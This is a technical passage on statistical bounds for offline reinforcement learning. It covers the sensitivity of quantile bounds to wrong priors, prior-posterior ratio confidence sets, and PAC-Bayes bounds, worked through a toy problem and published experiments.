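Suilen and colleagues also varied the prior strength in the grid world and found that it made little difference. They concluded that the method is not very sensitive to small changes in the prior. If they used their default prior interval, which excludes almost nothing, this result is weak evidence about the effect of a wrong prior.

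Their experiments with changing environments are a better test. After 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 trajectories, they swapped the chain's transition probabilities, which made the opposite action the best one. What the method had learned by then acted as a strong, wrong prior. They capped both ends of the strength interval so that new data could still correct it. Of the methods they tested, only linearly updating intervals reached the optimal policy both before and after the swap, and lower caps sped up recovery. They left out the Hoeffding intervals because the guarantee assumes a fixed environment. The experiments also needed some random exploration, especially in the chain.

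Only the interval update carries over to a fixed dataset, because the recovery depended on continuing to collect trajectories from the new environment, including ones for actions that the old policy avoided. Capping the prior's strength is still useful offline. For example, a user with a log of 10,000 transitions from a similar site could count it as at most 20 observations.

### Sensitivity analysis

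The simplest protection is to recompute the bound under several plausible priors and report the lowest result. If the right prior is among them, the lowest bound is no higher than the bound for that prior, so it holds with posterior probability at least 1 − δ even if the user doesn't know which prior is right.

Here are the 90% quantile bounds for the toy problem with the observed counts:

| Prior mean for the third successor | Strength 5 | Strength 10 | Strength 20 |
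| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| 0.6 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

A user who considers prior means from 0.6 to 0.8 and strengths from 5 to 20 reports a bound of 0.37 instead of 0.52. With a true return of 0.5, this rule gives a false bound in 17% of datasets, down from 62% but still above the accepted 10%. Including a prior mean of 0.5 lowers the bound to 0.34 and the failure rate to about 1%. Because 0.34 is still higher than the 0.29 from the flat prior, the user keeps part of the benefit of the prior knowledge.

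Varying the prior's strength as well as its mean is important because, at a fixed strength k, the range of posterior means is always k/(k + n) times the range of prior means, however badly the data conflict with them. Walter and Coolen (2016), in *Sets of Priors Reflecting Prior-Data Conflict and Agreement*, want the range to grow under conflict, and it does in the toy problem when the strength varies. With prior means from 0.6 to 0.8 and strengths from 5 to 20, the range of posterior means is 0.13 wide if the third successor appears seven times, 0.17 if it appears five times, and 0.27 if it appears twice.

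People can easily underestimate how strong their own prior is. Evans and colleagues show how to derive a prior from limits that an expert is virtually certain of. An expert who is 99% sure that a probability lies between 0.25 and 0.75, and thinks 0.5 most likely, gets a Beta prior with both parameters equal to 12. This prior carries as much weight as 24 observations, even though the expert's statement sounds modest.

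In a full MDP, the user should hold the policy fixed while varying the prior. Otherwise, the lowest bound may belong to a policy other than the one they deploy. The priors that give the lowest bound may also differ between policies. Three priors for each of 40 pairs give 3^40 combinations, which is too many to try, so the user can instead vary a few shared quantities, such as the prior mean of demand in the inventory problem.

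This analysis also works for state-action pairs without data, unlike a predictive check. Suppose the toy problem has a second action that never occurs in the dataset. Prior means from 0.6 to 0.8 and prior strengths from 5 to 20 give it bounds from 0.32 to 0.68, compared with 0.37 to 0.59 for the recorded action. Under the wrong prior alone, the user would choose the unrecorded action, because its bound is 0.57 and the recorded action's is 0.52. If the user compared each action's lowest bound instead, they would choose the recorded action, with 0.37 against 0.32.

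## Bounds that hold whatever the prior

Reporting the lowest bound from several priors protects the user only if one of those priors is roughly right. With the methods in this section, a better prior gives a higher bound, but the choice of prior does not affect how often the bound is false.

### The prior–posterior ratio set

*Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) builds a confidence region by keeping every parameter value whose prior density divided by its posterior density is below 1/δ. At 90% confidence (δ = 0.1), the region excludes a value only if its posterior density is at most a tenth of its prior density.

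The proof takes a few lines. Let θ be the probability of the third successor in the toy problem and t the number of times it appears in the data. Write L(θ) for the probability of t appearances if the third successor's probability is θ, and m for the average of L(θ) over the prior. By Bayes' rule, the posterior density is the prior density times L(θ)/m, so the ratio is

prior density / posterior density = m / L(θ)

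If θ is the true value, each t occurs with probability L(θ). Averaging the ratio over datasets therefore cancels the denominator and leaves the sum of m over all possible t, which is 1 because m is a probability distribution over t. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity with an average of 1 reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ, so the region misses the true θ in at most a fraction δ of datasets.

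The proof works for any prior that the user fixes before seeing the data. The average m is the prior predictive probability that Box and others use to check a prior. Here, a value of θ stays in the region if L(θ) is more than δm. A prior that predicted the data well has a high m, so it excludes more values.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas developed the method for drawing from a finite population without replacement, as in an opinion poll. In one example, an urn contains 650 green and 350 red balls, and after 61 draws they can conclude with 95% confidence that most of the balls are green. They note that the ratio can be used wherever one can compute a posterior, including by Markov chain Monte Carlo. The toy problem illustrates what the ratio would do for transition probabilities.

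The table gives the lower end of the region for the observed counts (3, 2, 5), next to the 10% quantile of the posterior. The last row adds a much worse prior, which has strength 20 and a mean probability of 95% for the third successor.

| Prior | Prior probability of five appearances | Ratio bound | Quantile bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Accurate | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
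| Wrong (mean 0.7) | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| Very wrong (mean 0.95) | 0.002 | 0.06 | 0.70 |

The true return is 0.5, so all four ratio bounds hold and two of the quantile bounds fail. As the prior gets more optimistic, the quantile bound rises, but the ratio bound falls once the prior predicts the data badly. The wrong prior does slightly better than the flat one because the flat prior spreads its probability over all possible counts, so it gives five appearances a lower probability.

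Under the wrong prior, the ratio bound is false only when the third successor appears nine or ten times, which happens in 1.1% of repeated datasets. The quantile bound under the same prior is false in 62% of them. Making the wrong prior stronger has little effect on the ratio bound. With the same mean of 0.7 and a strength of 2,000, the ratio bound stays at 0.16, while the quantile bound rises to 0.69.

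Waudby-Smith and Ramdas found the same pattern in their urn example, where an accurate prior gave the narrowest intervals and a "horribly inaccurate" one gave wider but still well-behaved intervals. They recommend a uniform prior for users with no idea of the truth, but add that the downside of a riskier prior is relatively small. A user can also hedge by averaging an informative prior with the uniform one. An equal mixture raises the very wrong prior's bound from 0.06 to 0.13 and lowers the accurate prior's from 0.19 to 0.17.

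The method works even for a prior that rules out the truth, provided one computes the ratio as m/L(θ). The user whose prior rules out breakdowns, for example, expects a return of 20 from a machine whose true return is 14.5. If the data contain ten steps without a breakdown, the prior gives them probability 1, so m is 1. The region then contains every breakdown probability q for which (1 − q)^10 is above 0.1, which means probabilities up to 21%, and the bound is 4.1. After a hundred steps without a breakdown, the bound is 14.0.

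### What the protection costs

Even with the accurate prior, the ratio bound of 0.19 is half the quantile bound of 0.38. It is also below the exact binomial bound of 0.27, which uses no prior.

Part of this loss comes from Markov's inequality, which is crude. Even a prior that put all its weight on the observed frequencies would give a bound of only 0.20. But no better inequality could recover 0.38. Any lower bound that has 90% coverage in every environment and never falls when the third successor appears more often must take some value ℓ when there are five appearances. If the true return is just below ℓ, the bound is false whenever there are five or more appearances. This may happen in at most 10% of datasets, so ℓ can be at most 0.27.

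No prior, however accurate, can therefore raise such a bound above the exact binomial one in this problem. The quantile bound can reach 0.38 because its guarantee holds on average over the prior. If the true return were just under 0.38, five or more appearances would occur in 32% of datasets, and the bound would exceed the true return in all of those datasets.

The ratio bound is loosest for actions that nobody has tried. With no observations, the posterior equals the prior, so the ratio is 1 everywhere and the region contains every possible distribution. The wrong prior gave such an action a quantile bound of 0.57, but its ratio bound is 0 under any prior. The same limit applies to every method with coverage in all environments, because an action's effects can't change a dataset that never contains it. Prior knowledge can raise the bound only if the user relies on it being true, for example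 by assuming that the action shares its parameters with actions in the data.

A wrong prior lowers the ratio bound less as data accumulate. With 1,000 observations, half of them on the third successor, the ratio bound is only about 0.01 lower under the wrong prior than under the accurate one. Both ratio bounds are a few hundredths below the quantile bound.

### Where a prior still helps

The exact binomial bound covers only a successor that the user picks in advance, so coverage in a full MDP requires a region for the whole distribution over next states. The ratio gives such a region in the same way, with a Dirichlet prior and the counts of all successors. *Gambling-Based Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Vectors* (2024) describes the corresponding construction for sampling without replacement, where the prior is a Dirichlet-multinomial.

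For n observations with frequencies p̂, the region contains every distribution p that satisfies

KL(p̂‖p) < (1/n) · [ log(1/δ) + log( L(p̂) / m ) ]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p̂‖p) is the average, over the observed transitions, of the logarithm of p̂(s′)/p(s′). L(p̂) is the probability of the data under the observed frequencies. The prior affects the region only through m, so it changes the region's size but not its centre or shape. The region is convex, so the worst case is easy to compute.

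In the toy problem, this region gives bounds of 0.13 with the flat prior, 0.18 with the accurate one and 0.15 with the wrong one. These are slightly lower than before, but they hold for any value function, including one the user picks after seeing the data. The distribution-free L1 set gives a bound of 0.03, which also holds for any value function. To cover several state-action pairs, one replaces δ with δ/(SA). If all three states of the original problem are uncertain, the bounds are 0.10 with the flat prior, 0.13 with the accurate one and 0 with the L1 set.

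The prior makes a bigger difference when there are many possible successors. Suppose there are 50, and all except the third are worth 0. With a uniform prior, the same ten observations give a bound of 0.002, because that prior spreads its predictions over all 50 successors. A user who expects the first three successors can give them the accurate parameters (6, 4, 10) and spread a single pseudo-count over the other 47, which raises the bound to 0.16. If the other successors are in fact common, the bound will be low, but its coverage is still at least 90%.

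The ratio at the truth is a martingale, meaning that its expected value after the next observation equals its current value. Ville's inequality extends Markov's inequality to such sequences, so with probability 1 − δ the region contains the truth at all sample sizes at once. This guarantee suits offline data, where the number of times an action appears may depend on its results, because operators often stop using an action after a few bad ones. An exact binomial bound assumes a sample size that does not depend on the results, so someone who keeps recording transitions until that bound exceeds 0.5 will eventually succeed even if the true probability is 0.5.

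### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds use a prior in a similar way. PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantees hold with high probability over datasets. Fard and Pineau (2010) introduced the first PAC-Bayes bounds for learning from a fixed batch of data in finite state spaces, in *PAC-Bayesian Model Selection for Reinforcement Learning*. The prior can describe either the environment's dynamics or the values of actions, and the bounds hold whether or not it is correct. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* explains that the bounds are mainly useful for deciding whether to follow the Bayesian posterior or the estimate from the data alone.

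Fard, Pineau and Szepesvári (2011), in *PAC-Bayesian Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extended the approach to continuous states. They point out that the earlier bounds were limited to small problems and worked best when the recorded transitions were spread uniformly over the states. In the newer version, the prior μ₀ is a distribution over value functions for a fixed policy. After seeing the data, the user may choose any other distribution μ, which need not be the Bayesian posterior. With probability at least 1 − δ, every μ satisfies

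average squared error of V ≤ (1/(1 − γ)²) · [ B + √( ( log(c₂n/(c₁Vmax²δ)) + KL(μ‖μ₀) ) / ( n/(c₁Vmax²) − 1 ) ) − W ]

The error of a value function V is its distance from the policy's true value function. The theorem averages this error over value functions drawn from μ and over the states that the policy visits in the long run. Vmax is a limit on the size of V, n is the number of transitions, and c₁ and c₂ are constants that depend on the environment.

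The first term, B, is the average squared Bellman error in the data. The Bellman error of a transition is the reward plus γ times V of the next state, minus V of the current state. A value function inconsistent with the recorded transitions has a high B.

The square root limits how much better V can look on the data than it really is. It contains the divergence KL(μ‖μ₀), the average under μ of the logarithm of the ratio of μ's density to that of the prior μ₀. The divergence is zero if μ equals μ₀ and grows as μ moves away from μ₀.

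The last term, W, is the variance of the sum of the reward and γ times V of the next state, given the current state. It corrects B, because even the true value function has a positive squared Bellman error when the next state is random. In the toy problem, the starting state is worth 0.5 and the next state is worth either 0 or 1, so the squared error is always 0.25. All of this error is variance, so subtracting W leaves zero.

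The divergence appears because of an inequality that holds for any function f:

average of f under μ ≤ KL(μ‖μ₀) + log( average of exp(f) under μ₀ )

Because μ₀ is fixed before the data arrive, Markov's inequality easily controls the last average, just as it does the prior–posterior ratio. The earlier inequality then extends the result to every μ at once, so the user can search for the μ with the lowest limit without losing the guarantee.

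### Choosing how far to trust the prior

Fard and colleagues tested this on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must climb a hill. They learned a policy and estimated its value function from a very large sample. They used the resulting weights as the mean of a normal prior, with a variance of 0.01 for each weight. They then moved the policy to a changed environment, collected 100 trajectories of five steps each, and computed new weights from this small sample.

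To combine the two, they multiplied the prior's precision (one over its variance) by a number λ before averaging. With λ = 0, the estimate uses only the new data, and with λ = 1 it is the usual Bayesian posterior. Their method uses the λ that gives the lowest limit in the theorem.

One new environment doubled the effect of the car's acceleration, but the value function stayed similar. The other kept the same dynamics but gave the car lower rewards at higher altitudes, which made the prior badly misleading.

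Their second problem was electrical stimulation of brain tissue to suppress epileptic seizures, in a simulator built from recordings of rat brain slices. The prior came from a policy that stimulates once per second (1 Hz). They used it to evaluate a policy that stimulates twice per second, which has a similar effect, and one that never stimulates. Here they had 10,000 single-step trajectories.

The table shows the average squared errors over 100 runs for Mountain Car and 50 runs for epilepsy.

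| Method | Car, similar | Car, new rewards | Epilepsy, 2 Hz | Epilepsy, no stimulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data only (λ = 0) | 2.35 | 0.03 | 0.0044 | 0.54 |
| Bayesian (λ = 1) | 1.03 | 2.38 | 0.0013 | 0.86 |
| PAC-Bayes | 1.03 | 0.07 | 0.0022 | 0.69 |
| Average λ chosen | 1 | 0.06 | 0.62 | 0.30 |

In Mountain Car, the method used the good prior fully and almost ignored the bad one. With the bad prior, its error was about twice that of the data alone, but the Bayesian error was about 80 times as high. In the epilepsy problem, the method performed between the Bayesian estimate and the data alone with both priors. It was about 70% worse than the Bayesian estimate when the prior was good and about 30% worse than the data alone when it was bad. Fard and colleagues attribute the weaker result to noise and to priors that were neither clearly right nor clearly wrong.

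These experiments tested priors on value functions rather than on dynamics. In the misleading Mountain Car case, the dynamics had not changed, so a prior on them would have remained accurate. A user who knew the new rewards could have used that prior to compute the new values.

### From value errors to returns

The theorem is more useful for choosing λ than for certifying that a value estimate is accurate. If rewards are at most 1 and c₁ and c₂ are both 1, then with the γ of 0.9 and the 500 transitions from Mountain Car, the 90% confidence bound on squared error is at least 99. Even a value function with no error on the data and no divergence from the prior could therefore be off by as much as 9.9, although no value in this problem can exceed 10. The bound can still rank different values of λ because the part that makes it so large is the same for all of them.

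Subtracting the error bound from the estimated return would give a safe estimate, but only if the starting states follow the same distribution as the states the policy visits in the long run, and the data come from the policy being evaluated. The second condition rules out most offline uses.

The constants in the bound are also hard to determine because they depend on mixing, which is how quickly later states become nearly independent of earlier ones. If successive states are strongly correlated, 10,000 transitions may carry only as much information as a few hundred independent ones. Fard and colleagues could bound the constants because they used many short, independent trajectories. The variance term must also be known or estimated. One way to estimate it is to sample several next states from the same state, but this usually requires a simulator. In Mountain Car the term was zero because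 the system is deterministic.

A more direct approach is to put the prior on policies and bound their returns. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, gives an upper bound of this kind and credits it to Fard and colleagues, but their theorem is the one above, about errors in value functions. A safe estimate needs the opposite direction. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and n independent trajectories, the lower-bound form is

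average return ≥ average estimated return − √( ( KL(Q‖P) + log(1/δ) ) / (2n) ) − corrections

P is the prior over policies, Q is the distribution the user chooses after seeing the data, and both averages are over policies drawn from Q. The corrections account for errors in estimating one policy's return from data that another policy collected.

The guarantee is for a policy drawn at random from Q, but users normally want to deploy a single policy. If P is a weighted list of candidate policies, Q can put all its probability on one of them, and the divergence is then the logarithm of one over that policy's prior weight. Users can set the weights from knowledge of the dynamics, for instance by solving the MDP under an informative prior and giving the resulting policy a weight of 50%. With 100 trajectories and 90% confidence, the square root is 0.12 for that policy. If the prior was wrong and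 the data favour a policy with a weight of 0.1%, the square root is 0.21. The mistake lowers the bound by 0.09, but the bound still holds even though the data were used to choose the policy.

Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, prove a lower bound on returns that takes the correlation within trajectories into account. They criticise the earlier theorem for going through the Bellman error, which makes the required amount of data grow like 1/(1 − γ)⁴. Theirs grows like 1/(1 − γ). For T trajectories of H steps and rewards between 0 and Rmax, the amount to subtract from the average estimated return is

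√( Rmax² · (1 − γ^(2H)) / (T(1 − γ²)) · τ · ( KL(Q‖P) + log(√2/δ) ) )

where τ is a measure of the mixing time, the number of steps the process needs to forget where it started. In their experiments, γ is 0.99, δ is 0.1, and each update uses 100 trajectories of 500 steps. With rewards of at most 1, returns can reach about 100. If Q equals the prior, the margin is 1.2 for τ = 1, 12 for τ = 100 and 36 for τ = 1,000.

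The bound holds whatever the prior, but it depends heavily on the mixing time τ, which users have to estimate. Zitouni and colleagues estimate τ from how quickly the correlation between rewards fades, and keep the highest estimate so far. They warn that an estimate that is too low makes the bound overconfident, so it can be false.

They used the bound to train policies for four simulated robots. The lower bounds tightened during training, and the policies achieved about the same returns as those trained with the standard algorithm that the method extends. But the method gathers fresh trajectories for every update and repeatedly moves the prior toward the current policy, so these results do not show how it would perform on a fixed dataset. The paper also describes two other recent lines of work that use PAC-Bayes bounds for exploration and for lifelong learning rather than to certify returns.

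The theorem's margin appears to be too small when the data come from another policy. To correct for the difference between policies, Zitouni and colleagues multiply each trajectory's return by the probability of its actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the old one. Their proof assumes that changing one step changes this weighted return by at most that step's discounted reward. But if the last action changes to one that the new policy never takes, the weight becomes zero and the trajectory's whole return is lost from the estimate.

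Treating each trajectory as a single independent observation avoids both this problem and the mixing time. If the user caps each weighted return at the largest possible return, the same argument gives a margin of about 16 in the example above. Capping can only lower the expected estimate, so the bound remains valid. But over 500 steps, the weight is a product of 500 ratios, which is usually close to zero and occasionally enormous. The cap removes most of what the enormous weights contribute, so the estimate may be far below the true return unless the new policy is very similar to the old one.
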